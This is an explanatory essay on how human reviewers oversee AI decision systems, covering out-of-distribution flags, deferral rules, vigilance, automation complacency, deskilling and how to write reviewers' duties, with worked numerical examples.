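A hospital can test every report of a new scanner because such reports are rare, but it has too many individual cases to test each one. Suppose a service handles 50,000 cases a day, and 100 of them are unlike anything its system was built for. An out-of-distribution detector flags 500 cases (1%), including 80 of the 100 unusual ones. The reviewers can read 600 cases a day, and they recognise 60% of the unusual cases they read. The number of unusual cases the service catches depends on which cases the reviewers read and whether a flag from the detector or a reviewer alone is enough.

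### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Cases read per day | Caught, of 100 | What gets through |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reviewers read only flagged cases and decide them | 500 | 48 | The 20 the detector missed and 32 that reviewers dismissed |
| Reviewers read everything and can see the flags | 50,000 | 48 to 92 | Depends on how closely they check unflagged cases |
| Reviewers and detector flag separately, and either flag counts | 50,000 | 92 | The 8 that both missed |
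| Reviewers read flagged cases and a random 100 of the rest | 600 | 48 | Nearly all of the same 52, but the service can estimate the detector's misses |

The first arrangement takes little of the reviewers' time, but a person who sees only flagged cases cannot catch anomalies the detector misses. Better reviewers could raise the 48 to 80 at most. They would also have no reason to suspect a problem, since the detector caught every unusual case they see.

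Having people read every case takes more than 80 times as many reviewers as having them read only the flagged ones. Automation complacency may waste most of that money, because reviewers who skim the unflagged cases are in effect checking only the flagged ones.

Hiding the flags until reviewers have recorded their own judgment prevents this, but then the reviewers' false alarms are added to the detector's. The detector wrongly flags 420 cases a day. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of ordinary cases, the daily total is over 900, and someone has to resolve them. Separate reading makes most sense where two people already read every case. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* replaced one of two human readers of eye photographs with an AI system and used arbitration for disagreements. This substantially reduced human reading, and accuracy was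 comparable in some settings.

The random sample catches few unusual cases. The 49,500 cases without a flag include 20 unusual ones, so a daily sample of 100 contains one about every 25 days. The sample is useful because it shows whether the detector is missing anything.

What reviewers may do with a flagged case also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who can only stop a system from people who supply the final decision or work with the system throughout. It notes that an earlier catalogue of ten designs included none in which the person abandons the task instead of correcting it. A person must be as capable as the system to correct the task, but need only recognise an error to stop it. Reviewers who are less capable than the system may therefore do better with a stop button and a specialist to call, although Chiodo and colleagues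 warn that people with only a stop button may be too tired or too timid to press it.

### When both miss the same cases

The figure of 92 assumes that the reviewers' misses have nothing to do with the detector's. In general,

*combined catch rate = 1 − m × q*,

where *m* is the detector's miss rate and *q* is the share of those missed cases that the reviewers miss too. Here *m* is 20%. The reviewers catch 60 of the 100 unusual cases in every row below, and only the overlap changes.

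| Overlap between the misses | *q* | Combined catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Unrelated | 40% | 92% |
| Large | 80% | 84% |
| Reviewers miss everything the detector misses | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the service pays people to read 50,000 cases a day, and they catch nothing that the detector would have missed. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built their model of people reading X-rays for cancer with a computer's help around this overlap.

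The size of the overlap is hard to guess. People's mistakes in naming distorted pictures overlapped less with a model's than with other people's, which is encouraging, but that was a different task. An illness that sounds normal to physicians and doesn't show up in a network's features would put *q* near 100%. The reviewers' overall catch rate doesn't show how large the overlap is, so the service needs a way to find cases that the detector missed and has to test the reviewers on them.

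### Learning from what the detector passed

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) use the random sample to set the detector's threshold in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*. The usual choice, a fixed threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs, missed 60% to 96% of unfamiliar ones in a standard benchmark. In their experiments, an expert reads every flagged case and a random one in five of the others. Each unfamiliar case in the random sample counts as five, because about four more like it probably went unread. If the expert finds 80 unfamiliar cases among the flags and four in the sample, the detector missed an estimated 20 out of 100, or 20%.

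The program then picks the threshold that flags the fewest cases while keeping the miss rate below a target, such as 5%, with a margin for uncertainty. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the experts are always right and that the mix of unfamiliar inputs stays the same.

The experts have to read every case until the program has enough evidence to set a safe threshold. In simulations, this took about 1,770 cases when 20% were unfamiliar and about 14,170 when 2.5% were, which is roughly 350 unfamiliar cases each time. If the same number were needed in the 50,000-case service, where only 0.2% of cases are unusual, its reviewers would have to read about 177,000 cases first, which would take them 295 days.

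The experts' answers can also improve the detector. In *AHA* (2024), Bai, Zhang and Nowak asked which 500 images from a mixed, unlabelled collection a person should label before the detector is retrained. Labelling images near the score where new and known categories were about equally common worked better than labelling the 500 that the detector scored as most unusual. The retrained detector missed 4.7% of unfamiliar images with the first approach and 8.5% with the second. Of the 500 most unusual images, 413 did come from new categories, but the detector's scores had already suggested this. Across five tests, their method missed 3.5% on average, compared with 19.3% for an earlier method without human labels.

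*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses physicians' judgments without retraining the network. It stores the network's features for each case a physician has judged, then adjusts the score of any later case based on the stored cases it resembles. With feedback on 5% of cases, the average AUROC on four collections of medical images rose from 75.5% to 81.9%. The gain was ten points on one collection of tissue images, but little more than one point on a collection of skin diseases.

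The program was designed to request labels for borderline cases, but labeling random ones gave an average AUROC of 81.4%, almost as good. So the random sample used to measure a detector's misses might also provide most of the improvement that borderline cases would. However, the labels came from the datasets, not from practicing physicians, who make mistakes and take time. In the 50,000-case service, reviewing 5% of cases would mean reading 2,500 a day, over four times what the reviewers can handle.

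### Rules for passing cases to people

Deferral rules try to predict which cases a person will decide better than the system. The simplest one passes on any case where the system's confidence is below a fixed threshold. A learned rule is fitted to past cases for which somebody has recorded the system's answer, the person's answer and the truth. It minimises the average over all cases of

*(1 − r) × (system's error) + r × (person's error + c)*,

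where *r* is 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, each error counts as 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it's right, and *c* is the cost of the person's time. The best rule defers a case when the system's chance of being wrong exceeds the person's by more than *c*.

The clinic's 1,000 heart recordings show how much the two rules can differ. The system was better than physicians on clear and noisy recordings and worse on the 50 from patients with mechanical valves. Suppose the system's confidence is low on the noisy recordings and high on the mechanical-valve ones. Suppose also that a physician's reading costs one-twentieth as much as a wrong label, so *c* is 0.05.

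| Rule | Deferred | Wrong labels | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never defer | 0 | 79 | 79 |
| Defer when confidence is low | 100 | 89 | 94 |
| Defer when physicians do better | 50 | 64 | 66.5 |

The confidence threshold makes things worse because it sends physicians the recordings that are hard for everyone. The learned rule does well, but only if its inputs identify the valves, for example through the patient's notes, and it has past valve patients to learn from. A deferral rule has no more examples of a new kind of case to learn from than the system does.

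### Deferral in medical screening

The best-known medical example is CoDoC. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built it to work with an existing diagnostic system that nobody can modify. It receives only that system's confidence score. For each score, it uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease, and defers to the clinicians where they have the advantage. Because a few hundred cases leave many gaps, it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores. With small samples this worked better than searching for the best thresholds, but with large ones the two methods were about equal.

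The researchers simulated CoDoC's use on the existing records of 25,856 women who had mammograms in England, where two people normally read each one. With CoDoC deferring some cases to the usual readers, readings per woman would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7. The programme would have recalled 41 women per thousand for further tests instead of 48, and found as many cancers. However, the clinicians had read these mammograms in the ordinary way, and might have read them differently if they had seen only the difficult cases that CoDoC deferred.

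The tuberculosis results are more relevant to reviewers whom the system outperforms. Five commercial AI systems read chest X-rays from Bangladesh better than the radiologists did, but CoDoC still improved three of them. One wrongly flagged 37% of people without tuberculosis, and deferring about a quarter of the X-rays to radiologists cut this to 32% without significantly reducing the number of cases found.

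The rule didn't improve the two strongest systems. To find out whether a better rule could have, the researchers fitted a much more flexible one directly to the test answers. Even with that unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help, but a system can become good enough that its confidence no longer shows where. Xu and colleagues' confidence-based routing left 93–99% of the questions with the AI and barely improved on GPT-5-mini alone.

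Later systems use the same approach. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies it to liver scarring, where radiologists were better at recognising advanced disease and the model at recognising early disease. Deferral reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) added a third option, passing the case to a person along with the AI's answer. On 324 chest X-rays, the AI alone judged 92.0% of findings correctly, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's answer 92.3%. An ordinary deferral rule did no better than the AI alone. The three-way rule reached 97.5% and passed 38% of cases to radiologists.

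That rule did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart. A hospital could then print the whole rule as a table of who should judge which finding. The gain is surprisingly large for a rule that can't tell one patient from another, so the result needs repeating on more images. Sun and colleagues also had to combine the readings of up to ten radiologists into one, so the result doesn't show how the rule would work with any particular radiologist.

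### Whether warnings help people catch errors

There is very little direct evidence on whether people catch more errors when they see an OOD warning. Most studies test other kinds of warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments with cues such as the AI's expressed confidence and descriptions of where it tends to fail. People who read such a description know what to look for, while an OOD flag indicates only that the input is unusual.

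The closest test is *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). People looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs that an AI system had deferred to them because it was unsure. They were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred the photograph but were not shown its prediction. This supports telling reviewers why they have received a case, though the reason in this study was the AI's low confidence, not the unfamiliarity of the photograph.

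Xu and colleagues' results also suggest caution about showing people the AI's answer. On questions where the AI's confidence was low, they showed people its two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right but by only five points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could have been chance.

People reject a wrong answer when the mistake is plain enough. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI system proposed routes through a maze, and some participants saw a highlight wherever its route crossed a wall. These participants relied on wrong routes less than those given a less obvious explanation. But the experiment had only 31 participants. The designer of such a highlight also has to know what counts as a mistake, and OOD detectors are meant for situations where nobody knows that.

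The literature lacks an experiment in which reviewers see the same cases with and without OOD flags, at a realistic rate of false alarms. Researchers would need to count both the errors reviewers catch and the good decisions they change for the worse.

### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

On a normal day, the 50,000-case service raises 500 flags and its reviewers can read 600. Suppose the world changes and the detector starts to flag 6% of cases, or 3,000 a day. The backlog is 2,400 cases at the end of the first day and 12,000 after five days. If reviewers read the oldest cases first, one that arrives at the end of the fifth day waits 20 days. Even if the flag rate then returns to normal, the reviewers can clear only 100 cases of the backlog a day and need 120 days to catch up.

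Raising the threshold would bring the flags back down to 600, but the system would then decide the other 2,400 unusual-looking cases by itself, just when it is least likely to be reliable. Hiring enough reviewers for the worst day would leave most of them idle on every other day.

The service has to decide in advance what happens to a case while it waits for a reviewer. It can let the system's decision stand until then, pause the case, or apply a cautious default. Pausing is not always the cautious choice. Driverless cars, for example, have blocked roads when they stopped to wait for remote staff.

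Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social media. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer. Platforms typically remove a post if its estimated harm is above one threshold, keep it if the estimate is below another, and send anything in between to a reviewer. Until it is reviewed, the post stays up or comes down, whichever is expected to do less harm.

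Suppose a post has a 30% chance of being harmful. A harmful post does 3 units of damage for every hour it stays up, and removing a harmless one does 1 unit an hour. On average, keeping the post up does 0.9 units of damage an hour and removing it does 0.7, so it should come down until someone reviews it. The review can prevent at most 1.4 units of damage if people would be interested in the post for only two more hours, but nearly 17 if they would be interested for a whole day.

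Fixed thresholds don't adjust for the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post for review only if the expected saving outweighs the delay to other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. When the queue is short, both posts in the example might get a review, and when it is long, only the second would. In simulations, this rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue. However, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer is generally less accurate than the system, the saving is smaller, and for some types of case it is negative, so those cases shouldn't join the queue.

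A sixfold rise in flags is also a warning, and reviewers needn't read all 3,000 cases to find the cause. Reading 60 chosen at random would take a tenth of their day. If most of the 60 come from one new camera or are in one new language, a single decision about that camera or language may clear most of the queue. If the cases are harmless, adding a few to the detector's training data may stop most of the false alarms, as it did with Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations.

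## Keeping watch when failures are rare

Reviewers who read the service's random sample can go weeks without seeing an unusual case. People miss things in jobs like this for three reasons. Their attention falls during a long watch, they find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, and they check a machine less once they rely on it. An unreported failure looks the same whatever the reason, but a remedy for one may not fix the others. A rest break, for example, can restore attention without making failures more common or the machine less trusted.

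### Attention during a long watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory test, people watched a pointer move round a clock face in steps and reported the occasional double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* describes sessions of more than two hours. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that attention in tasks like this usually declines within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15.

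*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews research on how vigilance declines during a task, starting with Mackworth's first paper on the subject in 1948. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, interrupting people for 30 seconds every five minutes also helped a great deal.

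Psychologists still disagree about what declines when a watcher tires. The watcher may become worse at telling signals from background, or may see signals as well as before but demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Most experiments up to the late 1970s pointed to stricter standards. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that people usually became worse at telling signals from background too. Recent work has questioned this, partly because someone who stops looking for a while would produce similar figures. The distinction matters because a manager can ask a watcher who has become too strict to report doubtful cases, but that won't help a watcher who has stopped looking.

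Many of the signals in these experiments appeared only briefly. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the early work that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. So the decline is probably a greater danger for someone watching a live display, such as a scrolling record of an AI agent's actions, than for a radiologist reading a scan that stays on the screen.

### Rare targets

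People who can look for as long as they like still miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested this by having volunteers search pictures for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

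Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect among experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

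The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six radiologists in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible. Besides the frequency of cancer, the settings differed in that those in the laboratory knew it was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference would, if anything, have made people try harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

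The radiologists also raised slightly fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Demanding more evidence before reporting something rare is often sensible. Under the break-even rule, a reviewer should seldom override a system that is seldom wrong. But this doesn't justify giving up the search early, which saves only the reviewer's time.

Rarity and poor attention are partly linked. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays contained a target. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. This suggests that a reviewer's mind can wander even while the case is on the screen.

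### Reliance on a steady machine

The classic experiment on automation complacency, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), used a simple flight simulator. Twenty-four people kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, and people had to catch any that the program missed. For half the people, the program caught the same number in every block, either 14 or nine. For the others, it alternated between 14 and nine.

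People with the alternating program soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the steady program caught far fewer, and it made no difference whether it missed two faults in each block or seven. Neither rare failures nor high reliability can explain this result, because a program that misses seven of 16 faults in ten minutes fails often and is unreliable. People seem to have made up their minds about the steady program early and stopped checking.

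They also had other work to do, and the researchers had told them to concentrate on it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who only had to monitor the program, and these people detected its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that a competing task can harm a reviewer's performance more than the monitoring itself does, at least over half-hour sessions with frequent failures.

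Experiments with recent AI tools also find that people rely too much on wrong answers, though few of these experiments test error rates as low as a good system's. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which the AI was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The fewer errors people saw, the more they used the AI. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments, some with mismatched faces made rare, in which performance fell steeply whenever the AI's advice was wrong.

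Whether reviewers correct an error depends on the effort it takes as well as on their trust in the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra work. An organisation can fix that without much trouble by making it as easy to reject an output as to accept it.

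### A tenfold improvement

If a system improves but its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, the number of errors that get through can rise or fall. Suppose the system handles 10,000 cases and its error rate falls from 10% to 1%. In Wolfe's experiment, the same fall in the frequency of targets lowered the catch rate from 84% to 70%. The table shows what would happen if reviewers' catch rates fell by the same amount.

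| | Errors | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old system | 1,000 | 84% | 840 | 160 |
| New system, reviewers as good as before | 100 | 84% | 84 | 16 |
| New system, reviewers miss more | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| New system, no reviewers | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 |

The improvement easily outweighs the decline here. Even with no reviewers, fewer errors would get through than before. In general, more errors can get through after a tenfold improvement only if reviewers had been catching over 90% of them. Reviewers who had caught 95% of the old system's errors would have let 50 through. If their catch rate then fell to 40%, they would let 60 through.

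Many reviewers catch far fewer than 90% of errors to begin with. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. With reviewers like these, a tenfold better system is certain to reduce how many errors reach patients.

Reviewers also need much more time to catch each error. At one minute a case, the reviewers in the table used to spend about 12 minutes for every error they caught, and with the new system they spend nearly two and a half hours.

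The decline in the catch rate matters more when the new system still makes the worst errors. Suppose 20 of the old system's 1,000 errors were exceptions, meaning kinds of case it was not built for, and the new system still makes all 20. Reviewers missed about three of them at the old catch rate and miss six at the new one. The total has fallen by four-fifths, but the number of missed exceptions has nearly doubled. Because these reviewers are there to catch exceptions, an organisation should count them separately.

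The decline also matters when the system breaks down. If a fault raises the error rate to 20% for a day, reviewers who catch 84% of errors let through 320 in 10,000 cases, while those who catch 70% let through 600. Reviewers may become more alert once they notice the trouble, but perhaps not quickly or fully enough. In the flight simulator, the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with the steady program then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others. Some users of the AI coding agent studied by Dissanayake and colleagues checked more carefully after seeing a failure, but the effect seemed short-lived.

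### How much checking is worth the time

Some of the decline may be a reasonable response to a better system. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise the total time spent, including the time needed to deal with missed errors later. If a draft contains an error, the chance of not having found it after *V* minutes is *exp(−V/κ)*, where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes if the worker finds it and costs *c* minutes if nobody does. The best checking time for a draft that is wrong with probability *q* is

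*V = κ × ln(q/q₀)*, where *q₀ = κ/(c − R)*.

Checking isn't worth the time if the error rate *q* is below *q₀*. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and dealing with one that gets through takes 600, so *q₀* is 0.85%. When 10% of drafts are wrong, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. When 1% are wrong, the worker should check each for only 50 seconds and will catch 15%. About 85 errors in 10,000 drafts get through in both cases, so the better system saves a great deal of time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Fewer errors get through only when the error rate drops below 0.85%.

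The exact balance depends on the formula for finding errors, and shifts if errors become harder or easier to find over time. The model also assumes the worker knows the true error rate. A worker who believes the 10% system is wrong only 1% of the time will check for 50 seconds and let through about 850 errors instead of 85.

Lijo tested this kind of mistake on an AI reviewer, which checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When Lijo told it errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People might not react so sharply, since the AI reviewer tended to check either everything or almost nothing. But the result suggests anyone setting a reviewer's workload should use a measured error rate for that kind of case rather than the system's general reputation.

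### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer who stops deciding routine cases may gradually lose the ability to decide them, as Bainbridge warned. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

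According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the examinations were not randomly assigned, and other things changed. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier.

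The researchers suggest, according to Scientific American, that continuous use of such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. That would be a loss of effort more than of skill, and three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least five millimetres across.

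| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it, and some of that gain remained afterwards. Most of the remaining gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, because those who found the fewest growths did few of the later examinations. The results make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced doctors, although the two studies counted different growths. But the AI hadn't helped them while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much.

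Learning with AI could even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection, but the study followed only six doctors.

All these doctors kept examining patients themselves. Someone who reviews only exceptions gets much less practice, so the colonoscopy evidence may understate the risk. Spotting an exception often depends on knowing how much ordinary cases vary. Many healthy children have harmless heart murmurs, and a physician who has heard thousands of them can tell when one sounds wrong. A physician who hears only the recordings that a detector has flagged may forget what a harmless murmur sounds like, and start to report every murmur or none. A reviewer doesn't need such practice to notice a heart rate of 600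 or a patient who is too old for the system. An organisation can therefore list the exceptions it wants people to catch and decide which ones require regular practice on ordinary cases.

### Breaks, reminders and known targets

Short shifts and regular interruptions are well supported as a remedy for falling attention, especially for people who watch a live display, but they are unlikely to prevent complacency. In the flight simulator, people with the steady program were already doing much worse after about 20 minutes, which is shorter than any practical shift.

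Researchers have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets, mostly without success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at, making them wait before answering, and splitting the picture in two. Having two people search gave mixed results.

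Making targets seem more common works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 pictures with known answers, and showing the students those answers afterwards, helped them find more of the Ts without increasing false alarms. An earlier version of the method also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases was no better than having two people read each case.

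A more basic limitation of the method is that practice with known failures may help reviewers find similar ones but do little for a kind that nobody has thought of. When Becker and colleagues' volunteers searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit of the extra pictures depended on how often each letter appeared in them. Eye-tracking suggested that people were looking for the features of the common letter rather than searching more thoroughly.

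Feedback can have a similar effect even if the work doesn't change. Epping and Caplin (2026) ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They kept the share of abnormal blood cells at 20% but varied how many appeared among the examples used for feedback. People missed fewer abnormal cells when those examples contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal cells, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

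### Unaided work and active tasks

One remedy for overreliance is to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the system's answer. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research in which wrong computer marks on medical images did more harm when readers saw them from the start than when they saw them after making a first decision. The face-matching study describes the evidence for this order as preliminary. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system may also cling to a wrong first answer, as doctors in the kidney-diagnosis trial often did when GPT-5 was right. When a first judgment conflicts with the system's answer, it is therefore safer for the reviewer to look again than to override the system on that basis.

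Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI to maintain their skills, and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. There is little direct evidence that these practices keep reviewers good at spotting exceptions. In another flight-simulator experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting harm when people took back a task after ten minutes of automation, but that is too short to test for skill loss, which happens over months.

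Physicians can practice unaided without affecting anyone's care. If the clinic's physicians decided 50 of every 1,000 recordings themselves, there would be about six more wrong labels, because their usual accuracy is 80.7% and the system's is 92.1%. The clinic can avoid these errors by recording the physician's answer but using the system's. It can then show the physician the ultrasound result as feedback, paying only for the physician's time and the scans.

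A more active question may also help people notice rare things. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. They found rare targets just as well as common ones. When other researchers added a second step, in which the same person decided whether the chosen item really was a target, people again missed rare targets more often.

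A service could use this idea by asking reviewers to pick the strangest case in each batch of 20. With 10,000 cases, that would produce 500 to investigate. A specialist or an independent test would have to settle each one, since reviewers' own yes-or-no judgments are the step that failed. Taylor and colleagues tested the method on items in a display rather than case files, so the service would need to test it on its own cases before relying on it.

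## Writing the reviewer's duties

A reviewer can follow an instruction to pick the strangest case in each batch of 20 much more easily than an instruction to "oversee the system." People who are told nothing more specific than the latter tend to do the job they already know.

### Checking exam marks without a procedure

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which 12 people who had marked student work before oversaw an AI system marking exam answers. Each received two exam questions, 41 answers per question, the points OpenAI's o4-mini had awarded, and a sample solution. The researchers explained that university rules required a person to check the marks and identify errors. Participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

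Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and didn't have enough time to finish. One participant knew that the task was oversight, but the layout of the answers was so familiar that they "reverted to old habits". In the discussion afterwards, all four groups thought it more realistic to check only some of the answers. They suggested checking answers with no points, full points, or no resemblance to the others, because they expected the AI to do worse on these.

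Participants also chose different errors to look for. Some looked for points that the AI had awarded wrongly, although one of them felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another participant looked for students who would fail because the AI had been too strict, reasoning that a few extra points do no harm. Others suggested starting with the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. A university could defend either of the first two policies, but nobody had told the participants which to follow.

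The researchers didn't count how many marking errors participants found, so the workshops can't show that checking extreme or unusual answers works better than re-marking everything. They had also asked participants to think about alternative strategies, which probably encouraged the change of approach. The workshops are better evidence of how people start, because even experienced markers began by redoing the work when they were given the role without a procedure. A reviewer who does this and is less accurate than the system will disagree with many correct decisions, as the physicians did with the heart sounds.

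Reviewers who check fewer answers still have to mark the ones they check. According to one programming answer, which o4-mini generated to resemble a student's, a program stops whenever a certain number is at least 5. In fact, the number also has to be odd. The AI marker gave the answer zero out of two. The zero makes the answer easy to select for review, but the reviewer then has to decide whether a partly correct answer deserves a point.

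The groups sketched screens that would make the role clearer. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer and had only a button to finish the whole task. One of these also separated finding errors from fixing them. The other added a "Board of Shame" where markers could share strange answers, and one participant promised to bookmark every odd case. The board was meant to make the work more fun, but it would also give the organisation a record of anomalies.

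### A job description for the clinic

Instructions for spotting exceptions have to name things a reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that can reveal a problem, including outputs that break a rule of the field, an unusual spread of outputs, and signs that the system is working in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A reviewer can see that the stethoscope is a model the clinic has never tested, even though they can't detect dataset shift from one recording. The table shows how the heart-sound clinic might write its list.

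| What the reviewer looks for | What the screen shows | What the reviewer does | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient over 21 or with a mechanical valve | Age and valve type | Holds the result and sends the recording to a physician | The physician |
| Impossible heart rate | Heart rate | Holds the result and asks for a new recording | The technician |
| Recording from another patient | Names and times in the recording and the notes | Holds the result and asks for the right recording | The technician |
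| Untested stethoscope | Device model | Holds the result and asks whether anyone has tested the model | The head of AI safety |
| Three faults from one stethoscope in a day | A log shared by all reviewers | Stops the system for that stethoscope | The head of AI safety |

None of these checks depends on whether the system labelled the heart normal or abnormal, so the clinic could hide the label from the reviewer to remove the temptation to judge it. The clinic would have to show the label for any added check that used it, such as looking for "normal" results in patients with a known heart defect.

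The instructions should distinguish four things a reviewer may do. In a query, the reviewer asks for information while the system's decision stands. A hold delays the decision, an override replaces it, and a stop suspends the system for a whole group of cases. Only an override requires the reviewer to know the right answer. If two patients' recordings have been swapped, for example, the reviewer knows the label belongs to someone else but doesn't know the right one, so they should hold the result. The clinic could reserve overrides for facts as clear as Meehl's broken leg.

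A reviewer doesn't have to be certain before stopping the system. In the clinic's test, the system labelled 92.1% of recordings correctly and physicians working alone labelled 80.7%. If physicians take over 100 recordings because of a false alarm, they will make about 11 more mistakes than the system would have. But if a fault has cut the system's accuracy to 50%, they will make about 31 fewer. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is more than

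*11.4 ÷ (11.4 + 30.7) = 27%*.

About seven in ten stops could therefore be false alarms without making the policy a bad one. A reviewer who expects blame for every false alarm will wait for much stronger evidence, so the clinic should say in advance that it expects some false alarms.

The time allowed also needs to match the duties. Suppose the reviewer has an hour a day for 50 recordings. At 30 seconds each, the first look takes 25 minutes, which leaves time for seven held results at five minutes each. On a day with 12 held results, the work takes 85 minutes. Unless the instructions say what should wait or who can help, the reviewer will probably rush the first looks or stop holding doubtful results.

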